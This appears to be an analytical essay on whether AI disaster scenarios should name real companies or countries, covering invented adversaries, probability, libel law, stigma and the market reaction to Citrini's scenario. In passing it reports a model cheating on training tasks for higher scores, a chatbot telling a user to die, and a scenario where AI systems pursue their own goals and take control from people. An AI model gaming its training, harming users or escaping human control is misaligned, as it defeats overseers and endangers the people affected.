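The US government used an invented enemy long before any of these. Its *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) describes 15 imagined disasters that officials used to prepare for real ones. The terrorism scholar Richard Jackson (2015) counts 12 that depict terrorist attacks by an "enemy cipher" called the Universal Adversary. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, Volume V* (2005) defines it as a "fictionalized adversary", which planners compiled from the known motives and methods of real terrorists.

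Scenario writers can invent an enemy and still describe it in detail. In April 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the Top Officials 3 exercise with 156 private organisations and more than 100 federal, state and local bodies. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) describes files on the invented enemy, called the Universal Adversary, that included names, photographs and driving-licence numbers. The files gave intelligence analysts realistic material to practise on.

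The department wanted realistic scenarios that didn't reveal what its spies knew. In the planning document, officials warned that they had no credible, specific intelligence of any such attack, and explained that pairing a type of group with a scenario was not meant to tie that type to the threat. In the copy released to the American Civil Liberties Union, censors blacked out the attacks but left these explanations readable.

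They were less careful with the categories of attacker. The 2005 manual divides the Universal Adversary into five kinds of threat, including the anti-globalisation movement, which it describes as "mostly non-violent". It attributes 70 terrorist events between 1998 and 2004 to groups in the movement, none of them in the United States. Peaceful protesters could fairly object to their movement being listed. Inventing an attacker protects real people only if the writer is also careful about the attacker's group.

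### A name makes a forecast less probable

Suppose a writer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some leading AI company will cause a disaster through a particular mechanism. If that happens, the writer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Company X will be the one. (Both figures are invented.)

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster happens, whoever causes it | | 30% |
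| It happens and Company X causes it | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |
| It happens and another company causes it | 0.3 × 0.6 | 18% |

Naming Company X as the cause lowers the scenario's probability from 30 to 12 per cent. Adding a name can never raise the probability, because every future in which Company X causes the disaster is also a future in which somebody does. Many people feel that the more detailed story is more likely, because it is easier to picture. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

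A writer might name Company X because it seems the most likely culprit, even if the chance that it would be responsible is only 40 per cent. If the disaster then happens as described, there is a 60 per cent chance that the writer has accused the wrong company. People might remember an accurate warning mainly for its false accusation.

Naming a company makes a prediction less probable, but the prediction can still be useful. A forecast of rain in Leeds on Tuesday is less likely to be right than a forecast of rain somewhere in England this week, but it is more useful to someone in Leeds. Similarly, an official who inspects Company X would want to know about the 12 per cent. It is a mistake to present the claim about Company X as confidently as the general claim, and a writer can avoid this by giving both numbers.

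The invented company OpenBrain is a neater solution. Its rivals are all a few months behind, so it effectively stands for whichever company is in the lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted people to be able to check their forecast years later, and the invented name still allows this. For example, they gave OpenBrain a revenue of $35 billion for 2026, which anyone can compare with the revenue of the real leading company.

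### Names that take over the argument

A name can also distract readers from the mechanism. If the journalist with the payment-network scenario had named a real network, its press office would have replied that the network is safe, and the public would have argued about whether to believe it. The operators of every other network with the same kind of backup could have ignored the article because it seemed to be about someone else.

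Readers' response to the date in *AI 2027* suggests that this worry is realistic. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Some readers took the date in the title as the whole prediction. In November 2025 the writers added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying they did not know exactly when it would happen. A company's name in the title would probably have attracted at least as much attention.

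Some critics concentrated on the substance of the forecast, which used an invented company called OpenBrain. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence", an objection that would apply whichever company was in the lead. Others still argued about which real company OpenBrain was, so inventing a company probably reduced this distraction without removing it.

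Kokotajlo had another reason to be careful, though it may not have influenced him. A former employee who predicts that his old company will end the world has to spend much of the argument that follows defending his motives.

### Accusations that nobody can support yet

Governments have had to think about when to accuse one another, because a mistaken accusation can start a conflict. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) proposed a voluntary norm that states should consider all relevant information after a cyber incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of tracing the source and the scale of the consequences. The experts added that signs that an attack came from a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusations against states "should be substantiated".

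After a real attack, investigators can examine computer records and question witnesses. Predicting that a named country will carry out an attack in 2029 means accusing it before any such evidence can exist.

The point about territory also applies to AI. One company may build a model, a second may run it, and an unrelated person in a third country may have removed its safeguards. Even after a disaster, the statement "Company X's model caused it" would not establish which of them was responsible.

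A country's record of stealing technology is evidence that it will steal again, but much weaker evidence that it will steal a particular model and so cause a catastrophe. A forecaster could fairly reply that a prediction is a statement about odds and accuses nobody, and the UN norms are non-binding and meant for governments discussing the past. But a writer can still publish the country's record, with sources, and leave the thief in the scenario unidentified.

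### Harm to people who share the name

In May 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked scientists, governments and journalists to stop naming new human diseases after places, people, animals, foods and occupations. WHO (2015) said names such as "swine flu" and "Middle East Respiratory Syndrome" had stigmatised communities or industries. Some names had provoked a backlash against religious or ethnic groups, created unjustified barriers to travel and trade, or led to the needless slaughter of farm animals. WHO's *best practices for the naming of new human infectious diseases* (2015) also aims to avoid offending national and professional groups. In The Nation's Health, Joni Scheftel, Minnesota's public health veterinarian, said such names could have an "almost unbelievable economic impact on producers".

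WHO's rules for naming diseases do not apply to names already in common use, because people rarely give them up. WHO therefore makes whoever first reports a disease responsible for following the rules. Someone who writes the first popular story about an AI disaster is in a similar position, because readers may keep associating that kind of disaster with the country or company the story blamed.

The comparison works much better for countries than for companies. Nobody in the Middle East decided to start the respiratory disease named after the region, but a company decides how to train and test its systems and may deserve a bad reputation. It also has lawyers and a press office to defend it. A country's name covers millions of people who have no say in its AI policy, and a story about Chinese spies could make people suspect a Chinese student in a laboratory abroad. *AI 2027* shields the companies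 and names China, which would be the wrong way round if preventing stigma were the only consideration.

### When a scenario can defame a company

Defamation law varies between countries, but a company that sues generally has to show that a statement makes a factual claim, that readers would take it to be about the company, and that it damages the company's reputation. If the claim is true, the company should lose. In England a business also has to show serious financial loss. In the United States a prominent company often has to prove that the writer knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

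A writer who uses an invented name can still lose a libel case. In 1910 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld damages for a barrister called Artemus Jones against a newspaper whose writer said he had made up a disreputable character of that name. In 1979 a California appeal court upheld a libel verdict over a novel because readers had recognised the psychologist Paul Bindrim in a character with a different name and appearance. A company could similarly argue that readers had recognised it in a scenario.

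For a scenario to be legally risky, readers must both recognise the real company and believe that the text states facts about it. Nobody in 2025 could have mistaken a description of events in 2027 for a report of what a company had done. The risk comes mostly from the background that writers add to make the future believable. For example, a scenario about a recognisable company could cause trouble if it said "In 2025 its managers hid the results of a failed safety test", because a reader might think this had happened.

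Forecasts that use a real name can also expose the writer to liability. Nobody can prove "Company X will cause the first AI disaster" false when it is published, so a court would usually treat it as opinion. Adding "because it has secretly stopped testing its models" makes a factual claim about the present. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that writers cannot escape liability for a false factual claim merely by presenting it as an opinion.

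The law gives only weak support to the rule against predicting a culprit, because a bare prediction is legally safer than a statement about a company's past conduct, which the rule permits. Many writers will still prefer an invented company, since defending against even a hopeless lawsuit takes time and money.

### What invented names can hide

Readers often recognize the real companies behind a composite. "OpenBrain" looks like a blend of OpenAI and Google Brain, a former Google research team, and "DeepCent" like a blend of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Tencent. Some critics said that OpenBrain was simply OpenAI. A defender answered that the story would make sense with another company in the lead. A critic replied that parts of it would change, since Google, for instance, would be more likely to keep a greatly improved model for its own use than to sell it directly to the public.

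If the critic is right, changing a company's name is not enough when its habits identify it. A disguised portrait may even be less fair than naming the company, because readers make the accusation themselves and the company cannot easily answer a story that never mentions it. Writers can reduce the problem by mixing the habits of several companies, or by inventing several companies that behave differently, as Özcan and colleagues did in their scenario about self-improving AI. In that scenario, FrontierAI pushes ahead while its competitor EthosAI urges the government to slow development.

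A more serious objection is that a composite can make the worst company look average. Suppose four of five companies with similar systems each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the fifth has a 2 per cent chance. The average is 0.48 per cent. A writer who bases an invented company on that average makes the fifth company look about four times safer than it is, and the others nearly five times more dangerous. Readers who see only the average will not learn that the fifth company accounts for about five-sixths of the total risk.

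Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this objection. They think the most reckless real companies would be much more reckless than Galvanic, and that those companies matter most, because if three responsible companies decide not to build a dangerous system, a fourth can still build it. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* they also say they expect real companies to make more and sillier blunders than Galvanic does.

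These writers see no need to name the worst company because they think even a more careful one would eventually make a mistake, since nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI want what its developers want. In their view, naming one reckless company would mislead readers into thinking that closing it would solve the problem. Someone who thinks good safety practices make a large difference has much more reason to want companies named.

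Invented companies also provide no evidence about real ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that nearly every chapter of the book either opens with an allegory or is itself a story. A sceptic can ask whether any real company has failed the way Galvanic does, however well its failures fit the plot, and answering requires facts about real companies.

Policymakers often need scenarios that name real countries as well. Nobody can design an export control for "Country A" or negotiate a treaty with it. The negotiators need to know which states make the chips, which have the leading companies and which might refuse to sign. A hospital, however, can prepare for mass casualties without knowing who caused them, which is partly why the *National Planning Scenarios* could use an invented enemy. *Building a Contingency Menu*, an article on American security planning, argues that terrorists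 adapt and rely on surprise, so planners should concentrate on the capabilities they will need instead of relying exclusively on particular threats or scenarios.

Scenario writers have reason to name countries as they are now, with their known resources and policies, but they can do this without forecasting which country will cause the catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues mostly avoid making such a forecast. In the ending where people lose control, most of the world's advanced AI systems turn out to have been pursuing their own goals, so neither the United States nor China is solely to blame. The scenario is not perfectly even-handed, since an earlier near-disaster involves a model from the invented Chinese company.

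### Naming what has already happened

Writers who invent the future culprit can still use real names for past events, as Kokotajlo and colleagues do throughout. They mention that Google's chatbot Gemini told a user to die, and that OpenAI's researchers caught one of the company's models cheating on its training tasks to get higher scores. Readers can look up the evidence for both events, which makes OpenBrain's troubles more believable than further invention would.

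AI companies' own disclosures in 2026 are especially easy to use, because the companies have already put their names to them. The two sentences below show how a writer could put a real incident next to an imagined one:

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a pathogen more dangerous.

In one scenario, a company called Quillmoor receives a similar request in 2029 and fails to block it because nobody retested the safeguards after an update.

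The record needs a source, and the scenario needs a plausible mechanism. Neither contains a prediction about Anthropic. But if the writer added that Quillmoor's founders had left OpenAI to build safer AI, many readers would recognise Anthropic, and the invented name would no longer protect it. The writer could avoid this by giving Quillmoor a different history and citing incidents from several companies.

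## What happened when scenarios and labels named companies or countries

Naming real companies in a scenario might affect their share prices, which can't happen with an invented company like Quillmoor. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published an economic disaster scenario about real companies, and the shares of many of them fell sharply the next day. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the effect of using real names in a scenario, but a lot of other news reached the stock market at the same time.

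### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, and the workers who lose their jobs spend less. Companies that sell to them then protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has lost 38 per cent of its value. Citrini wrote in the preface that this was "a scenario, not a prediction".

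Citrini attached invented events to real names throughout. In its scenario, the software company ServiceNow cuts 15 per cent of its staff, the delivery company DoorDash is the "poster child" for businesses that rely on customers' habits, and American Express suffers most when AI shopping assistants learn to avoid card fees. Citrini presented some of these events as headlines from real news organisations, such as a Bloomberg headline about Mastercard's results for early 2027. It also made up a quotation for Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US central bank in the story.

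Citrini described most of these companies as victims of the disaster and did not blame them for starting it. The episode is therefore evidence about naming companies in general, but only indirect evidence about the rule against predicting who will be responsible.

Towfighi reported in CNN's *Dow tumbles more than 800 points* that companies mentioned in the scenario "tumbled" on Monday. The table combines CNN's figures with closing prices from Briefing.com's daily *Stock Market Update* (2026) and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

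| Company or index | Named by Citrini? | Fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|
| KKR (private equity) | Yes | 8.9% |
| Capital One (credit cards) | Yes | 8.8% |
| American Express | Yes | 7.2% |
| DoorDash | Yes | 6.6% |
| Mastercard | Yes | 5.8% |
| Visa | Yes | 4.5% |
| IBM | No | 13.1% |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | No | 9.9% |
| Expedia (travel booking) | No | 7.4% |
| Ares Management (private equity) | No | 7.0% |
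| A fund of software companies | | 4.7% |
| S&P 500 | | 1.0% |

Shares in the six named companies fell at least four times as far as the S&P 500. But journalists tend to report the biggest losers, and Citrini mentioned dozens of companies, so the typical fall among them was probably smaller. ServiceNow, whose troubles begin the crisis in the scenario, lost less than the software fund did, falling between 3 and 4 per cent according to Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears*.

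Alap Shah, an investor who co-wrote the scenario, told Bloomberg that the reaction was "definitely larger than we expected", in an interview reprinted by the Taipei Times (2026). According to Oninvest, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said he would not have made the report free if he had known it would affect share prices. He thought it had given already worried investors something to focus on.

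Shah also said that his own investment firm generally holds short positions, which make money when a share price falls, against businesses it expects AI to disrupt. He may still have believed the scenario, but anyone who names companies in a disaster story while betting against companies of that kind should disclose the bet in the story itself.

### What else happened that day

The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and over the weekend he announced a new 15 per cent tariff on imports. Shares in retailers that depend on imports fell on Monday, including Williams-Sonoma, which lost 6 per cent. Tariffs are a good explanation for part of the market's fall, but they do not easily explain why credit-card and delivery companies fell so much more than average.

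Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, also reported that Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), had called an interest-rate cut in March a "coin flip". Waller had voted for a cut in January, so his remark could have disappointed investors, who generally like lower rates. But it is a weak explanation for the drop in stocks, because the yield on two-year government bonds fell slightly that day, and it usually rises when investors expect higher interest rates.

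AI had also been pushing software shares down for months. A wire report carried by London South East, a British financial website, put the S&P 500's software and services index more than 30 per cent below its October peak. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) described an earlier sell-off on 12 February, when investors punished companies that AI might harm and the S&P 500 lost 1.6 per cent. That fall was larger than the one on 23 February and came ten days before Citrini published its scenario.

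Some companies had separate problems. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000 after Anthropic described how its AI model Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many IBM customers use. A new security tool from Anthropic had been hurting CrowdStrike and its competitors. Private equity firms were under pressure because Blue Owl, which lends to software businesses, had restricted investor withdrawals.

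Journalists who covered the same day disagreed about how much the scenario mattered. Choe explained the falls for the Associated Press without mentioning Citrini. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) noted that the losses were concentrated in the industries Citrini had described. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first AI sell-off "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The Financial Times, quoted by Fortune (2026), described "an expensive market that is looking for an excuse to fall".

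The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic over the play. The blog post's effect on the market may also have been exaggerated, because a crash caused by one blog post makes a better story than a fall with six causes.

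### What an event study would need

Economists use *event studies* to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They estimate how far the share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day, and call the difference the abnormal return:

> abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. Suppose α is zero for American Express and β is 1.2 (both figures are invented). When the S&P 500 fell by 1.04 per cent, American Express should have fallen by about 1.25 per cent. It fell by 7.2 per cent, so the abnormal return was about −6 per cent.

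This calculation removes the effect of tariffs on the market as a whole. What remains includes everything that affected American Express in particular, and Citrini's scenario is only one possible cause.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of the same few days, shows how serious that problem is. It tested whether Anthropic's announcements about old computer code moved share prices. Over three trading days centred on 24 February, shares in eight companies that maintain such code fell by an average of 6.4 per cent relative to a group of technology companies, and shares in sixteen financial companies that use it fell by 2.6 per cent. The paper attributes the pattern to the announcements.

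Nearly all of the loss came on 23 February. Without that day, the first group lost only 0.9 per cent and the financial companies gained 0.3 per cent. The financial companies include American Express and Capital One, which Citrini had just named. The comparison group also includes two companies from the scenario, ServiceNow and Salesforce. If the scenario hurt them too, the study understates how far the other companies fell. The paper reasonably presents its results as exploratory, but the fall in American Express shares is consistent with either explanation, and daily prices are not enough to tell which is right.

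Minute-by-minute prices might help separate the effect of Citrini's post from that of other news. The post was already public on Sunday, yet Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised to see the S&P 500 open almost unchanged on Monday and briefly rise. If the named shares fell just as the post spread among traders, and before the other news arrived, the evidence that the post caused the fall would be much stronger. Researchers would need the exact time of each announcement and some record of when investors read the post.

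They would also need to know how unusual a 6 per cent fall was at the time. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, reported that individual shares had become far more volatile than the indexes (BIS 2026). If the standard deviation of a share's daily abnormal return is 1.5 percentage points, a 6-point fall is four standard deviations and almost certainly has a special cause. If it is 3 points, the same fall is only two standard deviations and much easier to put down to chance. Companies in one industry also tend to fall together, so falls at six named companies amount to much less than six separate pieces of evidence.

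On Tuesday Salesforce regained 4.8 per cent while American Express slipped another 0.3 per cent, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Decline on Week Start* (2026). The recovery at Salesforce looks like a correction of an overreaction. American Express may have stayed down because investors had changed their minds about its business, or because something else had caused the fall and was still affecting the price.

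The scenario probably lowered some share prices, given how closely the losses matched the industries it described. Nobody has shown by how much, or whether naming the companies had any effect beyond that of describing how they earn money.

### China in *AI 2027*

The effects of naming a country are harder to measure, because a country has no share price. The forecast *AI 2027* invented an American AI company but kept China's real name. It was meant to warn about unsafe development and described its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", but critics say that readers took it as a reason to race China.

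In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read AI 2027, the paper by Douthat's recent guest Daniel Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He continued, "And then we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.?"

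These remarks support the critics only in part. Vance had read a warning about losing control of AI, and when Douthat asked him about that risk, he raised the danger from China. But he probably did not get the idea from *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before it was published, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also left open a possible pause, which a committed advocate of racing would have ruled out.

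Leaving the rival unnamed would probably have made little difference to Vance, who would almost certainly have assumed it was China. It might have mattered more to readers with no settled view, but nobody seems to have compared what such readers believed before and after reading the scenario.

### Calling a disease the "Chinese virus"

Researchers have much more data on the effects of naming a disease after a country. The World Health Organization had advised against such names since 2015 when it named the new disease COVID-19 in February 2020. On 16 March, President Trump called it the "Chinese Virus" on Twitter.

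In a 2021 study in the American Journal of Public Health, Yulin Hswen and colleagues examined about 1.27 million hashtags from tweets in the week before and the week after Trump's tweet. They judged 50.4 per cent of the hashtags that appeared with #chinesevirus to be anti-Asian, compared with 19.7 per cent of those that appeared with #covid19. After Trump's tweet, anti-Asian hashtags also increased more alongside #chinesevirus than alongside #covid19.

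People who already disliked Asians were presumably more likely to choose the label, so the gap between 50.4 and 19.7 per cent does not show that the label caused hostility. The increase after the tweet is better evidence, but the same fortnight included a national emergency, school closures and the first lockdowns, which may have made people angrier whatever they called the virus.

Sean Darling-Hammond and colleagues analyzed tests, taken by 339,063 non-Asian people between 2007 and 2020, that measure how quickly people associate faces with being American. The tendency to see white Americans as more American than Asian Americans had been declining for years. It began to rise on 8 March 2020, just as terms like "Chinese virus" became much more common on Twitter and in conservative news. The reversal was stronger among conservatives.

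A difference between conservatives and everyone else is useful evidence because the pandemic reached both groups, but it is not conclusive because the groups were also hearing different things about China. The participants were volunteers who found the test online, and those who took it during the pandemic may have differed from those who took it earlier. The test also measures mental associations, which may not predict how people treat their neighbours.

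A study by Andy Cao, Jason Lindo and Jiee Zhong found that anti-Asian incidents increased sharply after Trump's first tweets with the phrase "Chinese virus", and that the increase was larger in counties that had voted for him in 2016. However, the campaign group Stop AAPI Hate opened a website for reporting such incidents on 19 March 2020, so people were more likely to report an incident that month than the month before.

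Together these studies make it likely that the "Chinese virus" label did some harm, although none of them isolates its effect. Naming a country once in a story would probably have a much smaller effect, because a president repeated this label to an enormous audience during a real emergency, and the disease had first appeared in China.

### An exercise and a market that people misunderstood

A scenario about an invented disease can lead to accusations against real people. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, an exercise in New York about an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. In the scenario, the outbreak began on pig farms in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. About ten weeks after the exercise, China reported the first cases of what became known as COVID-19.

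Conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had predicted the pandemic or planned it. On 24 January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre replied that "we explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". The theories spread anyway, and later that year a widely shared conspiracy film used the exercise as evidence.

Event 201's organisers named Brazil as the source of the fictional pandemic, but conspiracy theorists showed little interest in the country and accused the organisers, whose names were on the exercise. Even a scenario with only invented actors has real authors and funders who can be blamed. Bill Gates was already the subject of many other conspiracy theories, so some people would probably have blamed him without Event 201.

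DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the *Policy Analysis Market* to produce real forecasts. Traders would bet on political, economic and military developments in eight countries, including Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The designers hoped that prices would combine what different traders knew, because anyone with better information could make money by correcting them.

On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the plan, which Wyden called "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The project's website had shown sample bets on events such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. The Pentagon cancelled the project on 29 July, before anyone had traded.

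The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, later complained that the samples had misrepresented a project mainly about broader trends, such as economic growth and political stability. He analysed the press coverage and found that better-informed articles tended to be more favourable. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the market was cancelled so quickly that it is plausible few critics had studied the design.

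Some of the senators' objections had merit. Someone planning an attack might have tried to profit from it, and people in Jordan could reasonably have wondered why the American government was inviting bets on their king. Naming targets certainly made the plan easier to criticise, but so did the reputation of the man in charge, John Poindexter, who was already notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal and for a surveillance programme that Congress disliked. A market about "Country A" might have lasted longer, but its prices would have been useless to anyone making decisions about Jordan.

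### Whether an invented name would have prevented the harm

The companies that Citrini left out provide a rough test of whether a composite actor would have protected the ones it named. Citrini described the collapse of travel booking platforms without naming one, and Expedia fell by 7.4 per cent, slightly more than DoorDash. Ares, a private equity firm that the scenario didn't mention, fell by 7 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for KKR. If being named had caused most of the losses, the unnamed companies should have fallen less than they did.

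These pairs are suggestive at best. The casino operator MGM Resorts lost almost 7 per cent on the same day, so something other than AI may have hurt travel and leisure companies. Worries about private lending affected both KKR and Ares. Naming KKR may also have made investors sell its competitors, in which case a composite might have protected both.

A composite may protect investors less than any other audience, because they are paid to work out which real company a description fits. Many of them would have read a story about an invented card company with wealthy customers and thought of American Express. Some might have guessed wrong and sold shares in a company that Citrini did not have in mind.

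A true experiment on the stock market would require a writer to choose at random which of several similar companies to name, and that company's shareholders would bear any losses. Researchers could more safely test readers by randomly giving them the same scenario with a real company, a composite company or no company, then asking whom they blame and what they remember about the mechanism. If 30 per cent of readers blamed the real company when it was named, and a composite reduced this to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would be fairly cheap, but it would measure only the opinions of people who had just read the scenario, and those people are rarely the investors who sell shares or the officials who decide whether to race China.
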